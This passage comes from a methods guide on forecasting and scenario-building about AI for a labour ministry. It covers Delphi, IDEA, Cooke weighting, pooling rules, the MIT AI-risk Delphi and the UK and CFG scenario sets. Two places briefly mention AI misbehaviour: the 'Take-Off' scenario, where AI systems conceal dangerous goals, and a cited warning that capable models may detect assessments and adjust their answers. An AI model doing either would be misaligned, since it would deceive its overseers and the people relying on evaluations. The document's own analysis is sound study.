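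The best system scored 10.1 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed signals and false ones. No system covered more than 18.5 percent of the signals, and extra searching helped only up to a point. The task was easier than a real scan in that the systems knew which topics had later become important. But the scoring was harsher, since a signal counted only if its share of the topic's papers in 2024 was at least 20 percent above its earlier peak. A sensible suggestion could therefore still be marked wrong. The results don't show how well a panel of experts would have done.

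AI tools are probably most useful for adding items to the long list. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) recommends treating the tools' answers as starting points for expert discussion. Someone also has to open every source the tools cite. When Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft their review, the drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist.

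### Where existing forecasts come from

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and enter a probability or a date, and the platform encourages them to explain it in a comment. Metaculus combines the answers into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Users receive a score instead of betting money, and the score is designed to reward honest forecasts, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains.

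Trackers collect measurements, which yield a forecast only when someone extends the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles data on AI models, including the computing power developers use to train them. METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Other aggregators collect published timelines, as the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues does.

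| Aggregator | How it combines its material | When it changes | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | Median weighted towards recent forecasts | When users add or revise forecasts | October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Trends fitted to data on many models | As it adds models and publishes new analyses | Training compute growing four to five times a year (May 2024) |
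| METR | One task length for each AI model | When it tests a new model | At least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) |
| RAND review | Forecasts side by side, with a summary in words | Written once, in late 2025 and early 2026 | 2030s from markets and models based on computing power, 2047 from a survey |

The METR figure rose quickly. In December 2025, METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, already above the trend. METR now considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest reading is close to the limit of what it can measure. The RAND review has a different weakness. It is not a systematic review, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. They chose its sources using their knowledge of the field, and many came from blogs and forums.

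### How the collected forecasts can mislead

Suppose the ministry's team finds five dates for human-level AI. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, the RAND review and a newspaper article about the survey all give 2047. Metaculus gives 2032, and an invented model based on computing power gives 2031. The median of the five dates is 2047. But the three 2047 entries rest on the same survey answers, so the team really has only three sources. If it counts the survey once, the median is 2032, which is 15 years earlier.

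The survey of 167 foresight practitioners could easily be counted three times, because it appears in the World Economic Forum's paper, the OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, and the World Economic Forum's December 2025 article *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*.

Partial overlap is harder to detect. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, namely expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

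People who use different forecasting methods still read much of the same evidence. When METR publishes a surprising result, platform users may revise their forecasts, survey respondents may give earlier dates and modellers may adjust their assumptions. The team would then see three forecasts move because of one measurement. For each entry, the team should record the data behind it and what new evidence would change it, then group the entries that match on both.

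Averaging forecasts that use different definitions gives a date that fits none of them. For example, averaging the latest AI Impacts dates for every task and for every occupation would give 2070, a year that no group of respondents gave for either. Metaculus has a separate question on "weakly general" AI, and in July 2026 its forecast was August 2028, four years before the Metaculus date for the first general system. METR's 16-hour figure needs the same care because it is based on a 50 percent success rate, a much looser standard than the 80 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's question.

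Entries also go out of date. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies released major new models, and each in turn briefly led the benchmarks. AI Impacts' latest results have superseded the survey figure in the RAND review, but were already old when published. A list should therefore give both the date people answered and the date of publication.

Scanners also tend to notice what everyone is already talking about. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, attracted wide public attention. Security researchers then found that people were directing much of the activity. A panel that submitted its candidate signals that week might well have ranked Moltbook near the top. Asking who has heard of each candidate reveals this bias, and repeating the scan a few months later, as Nhokovedzo advises, shows which signals have grown or faded.

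### Whether to show participants the forecasts first

People who see a figure before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose five experts would privately say 2029, 2031, 2036, 2045 and 2060. If the organisers first show them a platform forecast of 2032 and each moves halfway towards it, they will say 2030.5, 2031.5, 2034, 2038.5 and 2046. The range shrinks from 31 years to 15.5, although the experts have learned only the platform's figure. If the team then reports that its panel broadly agrees with the platform, it counts the platform's forecast twice.

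There are still good reasons to show participants the forecasts before they answer. A workshop on office work needs payroll managers and labour lawyers, who may know little about recent AI models. Their own guesses about capability could be worse than a figure from people who follow the subject closely. Some experts will have seen the published forecasts anyway, so withholding them leaves the group unevenly informed. And if there is time for only one round of answers, participants who see the forecasts afterwards can't use them to revise what they said.

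Whether to show participants existing forecasts before they give their own depends on what the ministry wants from the panel. If it wants the best single estimate in one afternoon, showing the forecasts first is reasonable. If it wants to know whether its experts see something that the forecasting platforms have missed, the experts need to give their estimates first. In most cases the team can send out definitions, test results and adoption figures in advance, collect private estimates, and then reveal the existing forecasts and invite revisions. The facts sent in advance can also anchor people, who may infer a date from a steep chart of METR's results even if it shows no forecast, but participants would struggle to make estimates without them.

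The team should keep both sets of answers, because the difference between them shows how much the published figures influenced the group. It can also borrow the "heard of it" question from horizon scanning and ask each participant which forecasts they had seen before the workshop.

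## Getting forecasts from experts and combining them

The labour ministry's team has its questions and background material ready and now needs people to make the forecasts. The deployment question is whether, at the end of 2029, at least half of employers with ten or more office staff will use AI to complete some clerical process from start to finish. Answering it well requires knowledge of AI systems and offices, and a sense of how often forecasts of this kind come true.

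### Whom to invite

AI researchers know what current systems can do and sometimes what their colleagues will release next. Most have never closed a company's monthly accounts, so they may overlook why an office keeps a person in the process. Payroll managers and labour economists know why, but may judge AI by a tool they tried two years ago. Practised forecasters usually know less about the subject than either group, but they habitually check how often similar events have happened and have a record of scored forecasts.

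*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both a specialist field and AI development, and that such people are very rare. They said that some superforecasters might match specialists on certain tasks, but that nobody knows whether a generalist can judge how much a language model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread through other fields. Until it does, the ministry will have to find specialists and people who understand AI development, and get them to share what they know.

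The mix of people on a panel can decide the result. Suppose every AI researcher would answer 50 percent to the deployment question, every office specialist 20 percent and every forecaster 30 percent. A panel of eight researchers, two specialists and two forecasters has a median of 50 percent. With eight specialists, two researchers and two forecasters, the median is 20 percent, and with four of each it is 30 percent. These medians differ only because the panel's makeup changes, so the team should publish each group's answers separately as well as the pooled figure.

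Real groups can differ by much more than this. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the AI experts understood the danger better or whether people who already worried about AI were more likely to specialise in it.

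Self-selection also biases a panel, because someone who thinks AI is overhyped has little reason to spend an afternoon estimating its dangers. The team can invite known sceptics by name and record how many people in each group declined.

### Delphi

Organisers vary the details of Delphi, but most follow these steps.

1. They send each panel member the questions, the resolution criteria and the background material.
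2. Each member answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary without names, usually the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments.
4. Members answer again. The organisers ask anyone who stays well outside the middle range to explain why.
5. After two or three rounds, or when the answers stop moving, the organisers pool the final answers, often by taking the median.

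Suppose a junior payroll manager answers 60 percent because she knows that the country's largest payroll supplier will move all its customers to automated processing in 2028. A well-known economist might talk over her in a meeting, but in a Delphi the whole panel sees her reason without her name or rank and can check it. However, panellists communicate only through the organisers, so they can't ask her questions directly. If the organisers shorten her argument to "suppliers are automating", the panel won't learn that the largest supplier is moving all its customers in 2028.

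Dalkey tested the method at RAND in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions whose answers could be looked up in an almanac. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed later experiments in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. This is fairly good evidence for using Delphi instead of an unstructured meeting, but weaker evidence for using it instead of a plain survey, because the typical gain was modest and many of the experiments used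 students and factual questions. Participants may partly remember the answer to a factual question, which they can't do when forecasting something like clerical work in 2029.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It keeps Delphi's private answers but lets people talk to each other between them.

First, each person studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on one number and adding a narrow margin around it. For a quantity, each person also states how confident they are that the true value lies inside their range. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion about what the question means and what evidence people have used. The group does not try to agree. Each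 person answers again in private, and the organisers pool these second answers, usually with a simple average.

Because people choose their own confidence levels, the organisers have to put the ranges on a common scale. Suppose an office manager estimates that 30 percent of employers will use AI in this way, with a range of 20 to 50 percent, and is 60 percent confident in that range. To convert it to an 80 percent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60. The lower distance grows from 10 points to 13.3 and the upper from 20 to 26.7, which gives a range of about 17 to 57 percent. This assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which is only a rough approximation.

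Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to estimate 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second answers were better than the first. Since the same people gave both sets of answers, extra reading and time to reconsider may explain some of the improvement.

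IDEA is probably the best of the four procedures for the ministry, because the researchers and payroll managers on the ministry's panel need to correct each other's misunderstandings. They can do this in an hour of conversation, but only slowly through written summaries.

### Cooke's method

Delphi and IDEA normally give each expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or will know them soon, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high value.

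If her uncertainty is realistic, about 5 percent of the true values will fall below her ranges, 45 percent in the lower half, 45 percent in the upper half and 5 percent above. With 20 test questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is the probability of getting a mismatch at least as large as hers if she were perfectly calibrated. The table gives the scores of three invented experts, calculated with the standard chi-squared approximation.

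| Expert | Below range | Lower half | Upper half | Above range | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farah | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Goran | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Helen | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.00001 |

The organisers multiply each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for people who give narrower ranges. They can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. If these three have equal information scores, Farah gets about 90 percent of the total weight, Goran about 10 percent and Helen almost none. Goran gets so little because his ranges missed the truth six times, when two misses would have been normal. Helen may still have had the best reasons of the three, so it makes sense to collect reasons from everyone.

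Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this weighting with equal weights in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, using 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. When they set the weights and scored the result on the same questions, Cooke's weights won in 32 studies. That test is too easy, so they also set the weights on 80 percent of the test questions and scored them on the rest. Cooke's weights then won in 26 of the 33. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated on the new questions than the equally weighted ones. (One of the two researchers invented the method, though the cross-check is a fair one.)

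The method depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one. The ministry could ask its panel about last quarter's business survey before the statistics office publishes it. A person who does well has shown that she understands how offices use AI now and knows the limits of her knowledge. This is useful for a forecast about 2029, but it is much less clear that the same people deserve the extra weight in a forecast about 2040.

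### Asking the same panel again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Every month, the institute sends new questions to roughly 340 experts, who are computer scientists, staff at AI companies, economists and people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and a sample of the public answer many of the same questions, so readers can compare the groups.

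Surveying the same people each time makes changes in the median forecast easier to interpret. If five experts answer 10, 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent in the first survey, the median is 20. If the two with the highest answers then leave and the others repeat theirs, the median falls to 10 percent although nobody has changed their mind. A survey that draws new respondents each time cannot easily separate changes in membership from changes in opinion. LEAP can restrict the comparison to people who answered both times.

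Monthly questions also build up a record of each member's accuracy, because some of the events resolve while the panel is running. But answering them takes a lot of time. Members may answer quickly when they are busy, and those who stay for three years are likely to be unusually interested in forecasting. LEAP is designed to track opinion, so a ministry that wants its experts to learn from each other would need to add a discussion.

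### Five forecasts and three pooled answers

Suppose the ministry's five experts still give 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent for the deployment question after their discussion. The median is 10 percent and the mean is 21.4 percent.

A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 10 percent becomes 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The five answers become odds of 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.150, which converts back to a probability of about 13 percent (0.150/1.150).

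The rules respond very differently when one expert moves, as the last two columns show.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 90%, not 60% | Lowest answer is 0.01%, not 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 21.4% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | 17.7% | 4.9% |

The median is easiest to defend when some answers may be unreliable, for instance because a member misread the question or wanted to push the result in one direction. But, as in a horizon scan, a lone dissenter who may know more than the others has little effect on the median.

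The mean suits a team that thinks one of the five is roughly right but cannot tell which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the probability of the event is the average of their answers. A single high answer still raises the mean, which matters when the event would be very harmful.

When new evidence changes everyone's odds by the same factor, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the team updates before or after pooling. Suppose the panel learns of a survey result that doubles everyone's odds. The team gets 23 percent whether it doubles each person's odds and pools again or doubles the pooled odds. With the mean, updating each person first gives 31 percent, while updating the pooled figure gives 35 percent. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to extreme confidence. A single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other four members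 think. The geometric mean is most defensible when the members are practised enough to distinguish meaningfully between 2 percent and 0.01 percent.

The choice of rule can change a decision. Suppose the ministry can spend €1 million now on a retraining scheme that would save €8 million if the event happens. The scheme is worth its cost if the probability is above 12.5 percent. The median is below that threshold, the mean is above it, and the geometric mean of odds is just above it. The team should therefore choose the rule before it sees the answers, so that nobody is tempted to pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

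The team needs to publish the spread of answers, whichever pooling rule it uses. Another panel might answer 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 percent, which also has a median of 10, and an official could treat that panel's median as a settled opinion. With the first panel, she should find out why one expert says 2 percent and another 60, because learning who is right would be more useful than any pooling rule. Jackson and colleagues make the same case for comparing several risk models, since the points where the models diverge show which assumptions matter most. A team with five experts can list every answer without names, while a team with hundreds can chart the whole distribution.

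### The MIT Delphi on AI risks

The June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues is among the largest Delphi studies of AI. Its experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

The team recruited 272 people from 37 countries through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It could track responses for the first two routes, through which it approached 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. University staff formed the largest group, and nine members worked at leading AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also lists risk practitioners from financial services and staff from the Korean and British AI safety institutes. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study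 and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Members rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies continued as before and once assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures. In later rounds they saw charts of the group's answers and the written comments, with summaries that a language model helped produce, and could revise their answers.

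The table lists the five risks the panel rated most severe if nothing changed. Severity is the average position on the scale of harm, where 5 is catastrophic.

| Risk | Members claiming expertise | Average severity | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
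| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order of these five means very little, because their average severity differs by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their intervals overlap. The interval for false information also extends below 10 percent, so even its place among the 18 is uncertain. These intervals describe how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts' shared opinion may be from the truth.

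#### What counted as a catastrophe

The top level covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm in eight other areas, such as a total surveillance state. The team had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. Six people who tried out the survey thought this was too low, and some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold, but the level below still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to put it in.

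Members could also read the scale's "over five years" in two ways, as a running total of losses or as the period in which one sudden event might happen. Annual losses of $20 billion would reach the $100 billion threshold by 2030 without any single disaster. At least one member was thinking in annual totals and wrote, about discrimination by AI systems, that practical measures "will struggle to keep it under $20 billion annually". Another may have reserved the top level for a sudden event. For risks such as fraud or discrimination, members who expect the same future could therefore give very different probabilities.

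News coverage made the result sound deadlier than it was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that AI had a 20 percent chance of acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The figure, about 21 percent, includes every way of reaching the top level, so a member could have given it while expecting no deaths.

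Other sources define catastrophe differently. California's law on advanced AI, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison required about 800 million deaths, and their participants gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Because the definitions differ, these low numbers neither contradict nor support the panel's 21 percent. Saeri and colleagues also call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose test, since a forecast of 2.1 percent would also pass.

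#### How the panel's answers became one number

The published probabilities are means. If eight people out of ten say 5 percent and two say 85 percent, the mean is 21 percent and the median is 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that members diverged sharply over the probability of catastrophe, so the medians may well be lower than the published figures. The team tested for consensus only on the ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, not on the probability estimates. It would therefore be wrong to say that the experts agreed about the 18 risks.

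Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would occur, and they warn readers not to infer it from the separate estimates. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But the risks overlap, and one event could count under several headings. If they overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the estimate for the most likely one, 21.5 percent.

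Having people rate only their own fields makes sense because a specialist in bioweapons may know little about energy use. It could also raise the figures, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, because people often specialise in what worries them. The survey's rankings differed depending on who answered and what they were asked. When all 272 members picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came twentieth when specialists in that risk rated its severity. False information was in the top five for severity but was not among the five most common concerns.

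#### Dropout and movement between rounds

Of the 272 panel members, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21 percent) dropped out. That is good retention for a long survey, and the prospect of authorship may have helped, since many of the paper's 188 authors were panel members. The group sizes in the paper include the members who dropped out. If those members were less worried than the ones who stayed, their views had less influence on the later rounds, although their first answers may still count.

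For a Delphi study, the paper includes surprisingly little about how opinions changed. Its figures and supplementary files present the ratings but don't compare the first round with the last, so readers can't tell whether two rounds of feedback changed the probabilities, narrowed the spread or did neither. To save time, the organisers also filled in each person's previous answers in advance, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. An answer that stayed the same for three rounds might reflect a firm view or fatigue. The data are public, so other researchers can investigate both the changes between rounds and the effect of using medians.

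Despite these weaknesses, the study is useful to a government deciding which risks to examine more closely. The written reasons are probably its most valuable part, because an official can check them one by one. The probabilities are a poor basis for a cost-benefit calculation. Saeri and colleagues themselves describe them as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

### When agreement comes from pressure

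Suppose the ministry's five experts see each other's answers of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 percent and then revise them to 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 percent. The median is still 10, but the mean has fallen from 21.4 to 10.8, and the panel looks far more certain because the range has narrowed from 58 points to seven.

This may be real progress. The payroll manager who said 60 percent may have learned that the supplier had postponed its new system, or she may have seen that she was alone and not wanted to look foolish. Anonymity protects her from a senior colleague's disapproval, but she can still see what the majority answered. Part of Sackman's criticism of Delphi at RAND was that repeatedly showing people the group's answer can produce agreement without improving the answer.

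Moving towards the majority is sometimes reasonable. If four people with separate sources of information all give low probabilities, a fifth who gave a higher one has good reason to doubt it. But if all four have read the same consultancy report, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. The ministry can ask members what their estimates are based on before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

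As simple precautions, the team can require a reason for each change and count how many people moved towards the median without giving a new argument. It can also circulate the reasons before the numbers. With a large panel, it can ask some members to answer twice without seeing anyone else's views, to measure how much people change their answers just by thinking again. It should also publish the first answers next to the final ones.

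A rule for declaring consensus can mislead as well. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90 percent of the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility to lie within one point of the median, and a majority to be at the median itself. (The main text sets that majority at more than 60 percent, but a supplementary file says more than 50.) They found the strongest agreement at the extremes. Of the combinations with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent reached consensus, compared with 14 percent for "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference. When the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least about half the ratings must be 5s, because nobody can go higher, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require that many 3s.

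### Language models as simulated experts

Some researchers propose replacing part of the panel with language models told to answer as experts. Ross and Ross (2026) simulated a whole panel in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed. They had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, one each for policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. For each item, every simulated expert had to state a position and challenge the others. The simulated experts were instructed not to agree too quickly, but they had to finish with one consensus answer and a reason for it.

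Ross and Ross begin their defence by pointing out that organisers of human panels often choose a small group of experts, that a majority or a forceful individual can determine the outcome, and that reports rarely record dissent. Human panels are also slow. The German exercise used 15 factors with three possible states each, and the panel had to score how every state of one factor affects every state of every other, which required 1,890 scores. At one minute each, a human panel would need more than 31 hours. A model can do the work cheaply, repeat it with different assumptions and keep a full transcript.

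These advantages matter, especially for a small team that could not afford a human workshop, but the design brings back some of the problems it is meant to solve. Asking a group helps when its members make different mistakes, but five roles played by one model share the same training data and are likely to share its errors. Ross and Ross mention using several different models as the experts, which would help somewhat, though many models learn from similar text. Requiring a consensus on every item also creates the pressure that Ross and Ross criticise in human workshops.

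The transcript is a limited safeguard. It has more than 250,000 words, which would take about 17 hours to read. A reader can follow the argument the model wrote for each score, but this does not prove that the argument produced the score or that the score is right.

Jackson and colleagues found their workshop divided over simulated experts. Some participants worried about the lack of validation, while others wanted to explore the idea because suitable human experts are scarce and expensive. Several studies have reported that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of humans or with known results, but highly correlated estimates can still contain large errors. If humans give four risks 2, 5, 10 and 15 percent and a model gives them 8, 20, 40 and 60, the correlation is perfect even though each of the model's estimates is four times the human one. Other work that Jackson and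 colleagues cite found that models favour well-documented subjects and that different models give inconsistent answers.

A further difficulty is specific to forecasts about AI, where a model may have to judge how dangerous models like itself will become. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may detect when they are part of an assessment and adjust their answers. Policymakers may also distrust a simulated panel even if it is accurate. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining models with human oversight, within the same kind of structured process that human experts follow.

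Before relying on the simulated panel, the ministry could give it and the human experts the same 40 questions about events in the next six months, all later than the model's training data, and score both sets of answers. Until it has the results, it would do better to use the model before the experts' discussion, to look for unclear wording in the questions and for arguments that none of the experts has raised.

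## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

The labour ministry's panel has put a probability on the deployment question, but officials can't learn from that figure what else would be true if the event happened. Half of employers might automate a clerical process in a country where former clerks soon find other work, or in one where most of them don't. Scenarios describe such combinations. Several teams working on AI have used morphological analysis to avoid writing only the two or three futures that come to mind first. They list the possible states of several factors, form every combination and remove the inconsistent ones.

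### The UK scenarios of 2023

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), is a good example of the procedure. GO-Science built the scenarios in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts in universities, companies and government departments. It worked quickly so that the results could inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November.

The team grouped 27 uncertainties into five critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose course is unknown. It then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of the five.

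| Factor | One extreme in 2030 | The other extreme in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | AI improves gradually and responds only when asked | An early AGI acts without human input and improves itself |
| Access | A few large companies control the models | Start-ups and open-source developers spread them widely |
| Safety | Safety work keeps pace with AI development | Safety work falls behind |
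| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life and business | AI plays a large part in both |
| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and go separate ways |

Five factors with two states each give 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13.

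GO-Science does not list the 19 combinations it rejected, but it reports the experts' views on some of the pairs. For instance, they considered international cooperation difficult when nobody controls access to AI. Suppose the team had ruled out open access together with high cooperation. The other three factors could still take either state, so this rule would remove 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations and leave 24. A second rule, against highly capable AI with open access, would also cover eight combinations, but the first rule would already have removed four of them, so 20 would remain.

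The team can't have applied that second rule strictly, because one of its final scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has the highest score for both capability and access. The experts said only that high capability fits better with controlled access.

Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting. A vote can still select two similar futures if both are popular, which may have happened here. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the revised set, merges two of the five, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, because they overlapped.

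### The revision of 2026

The revised set, published in June 2026, has six factors, each scored on a five-point scale. That allows 15,625 combinations, but the team used the scale mainly to rework its existing scenarios. The scores run from the lowest to the highest outcome that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

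| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and organisations limit what AI may do alone | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, while cheap open-weight models and misuse spread | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues and AI mostly assists workers | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
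| Transformation Economy | Progress continues and AI replaces many office workers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Progress accelerates and AI systems conceal dangerous goals | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.)

The sixth factor, job displacement, came out of peer review. In 2023, job losses were part of the use factor, which mixed how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. For the labour ministry, separating the two is the most useful change in the revision. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and almost the same adoption score. But in Augmented Growth, many new roles appear and unemployment stays stable, while in Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

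Augmented Growth is also the more favourable scenario that the first set lacked. In 2023, GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action. The scenarios excluded new UK government action so that officials could test their own policies against them. Like the first set, the 2026 set excludes such action and gives no likelihoods.

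The scenarios are meant to leave out UK government decisions, but Augmented Growth seems to depend on one. In that scenario, the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI systems. An official therefore can't use it as a neutral test of whether the UK should join such standards.

The set also lacks a future with very capable AI and low adoption. The three scenarios that score 3 or more for capability all score at least 4 for adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that legal barriers, restricted access or organisational habits could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable. In that future, the labour ministry would probably regret closing its clerical courses early, so it could reasonably write a sixth scenario to cover it.

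Screening by pairs can exclude plausible scenarios. The experts in 2023 thought people and businesses were unlikely to trust unsafe AI, so they matched low safety with low use. A strict rule against AI that is both unsafe and widely used would have excluded Take-Off, which scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption. That pair makes sense when cooperation is also low, because an arms race then pushes governments and companies to adopt the systems in a hurry. Before removing a pair, a team should ask whether a third factor could make the two outcomes plausible together.

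### The 512 combinations of the Centre for Future Generations

CFG's nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. CFG removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and describes four rules for doing so.

| Combination removed | Reason given |
| --- | --- |
| No automated AI research and no method for aligning very capable AI | Misalignment matters less if AI can't automate research |
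| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no international agreement | These cannot all be true |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more to policymakers |
| A strategic US–China race without automated AI research | Governments would be unlikely to race without rapid gains |

(To align an AI system means to make it share its developer's goals.)

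These rules leave 210 combinations (2 × 7 × 3 × 5). No rule involves whether AI agents are economically useful, so that factor can take either of its two states. Front-runner, US lead and agreement have eight combinations, of which seven remain. Open-weight models and guardrails against misuse have four, of which three remain. Automated research, alignment and the US–China race have eight, of which five remain.

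CFG says openly that the third rule left these futures out "not because it is unlikely" that they will happen. Omitting them would be a serious loss for the labour ministry, whose horizon scan had listed capable models on ordinary office computers as a signal. Such models could change clerical work a great deal without anyone using them for an attack. The UK set has the same gap, since its only scenario with an access score above 3, Open Frontier, has a security score of 2.

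CFG's coding of this rule also contradicts its explanation. The code rejects futures with open-weight models = 1 and guardrails against misuse = 0. CFG defines 0 as guardrails too weak to prevent large-scale misuse, so the code removes the futures that CFG says it wanted to keep. Changing the 0 to a 1 would not fully solve the problem, because the definition covers only guardrails in closed models and biological design tools. The mistake probably affects only the write-up, since one of the finished scenarios, Decentralised Mayhem, features AI-driven cyberattacks. Both codes give the same total of 210, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

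The second rule relies on the narrow American lead, which CFG defines inconsistently. It makes sense only if the lead is less than a year. An American company that is a year ahead of every competitor can't be less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but it can easily be at least a year ahead. Even then, the rule has an awkward result. If a Chinese company were the clear front-runner, the best American developer would be behind it and so, read literally, less than a year ahead. The rule removes that future although nothing in it conflicts. (The exception for an international agreement is sensible, because the front-runner could then be a multinational consortium.)

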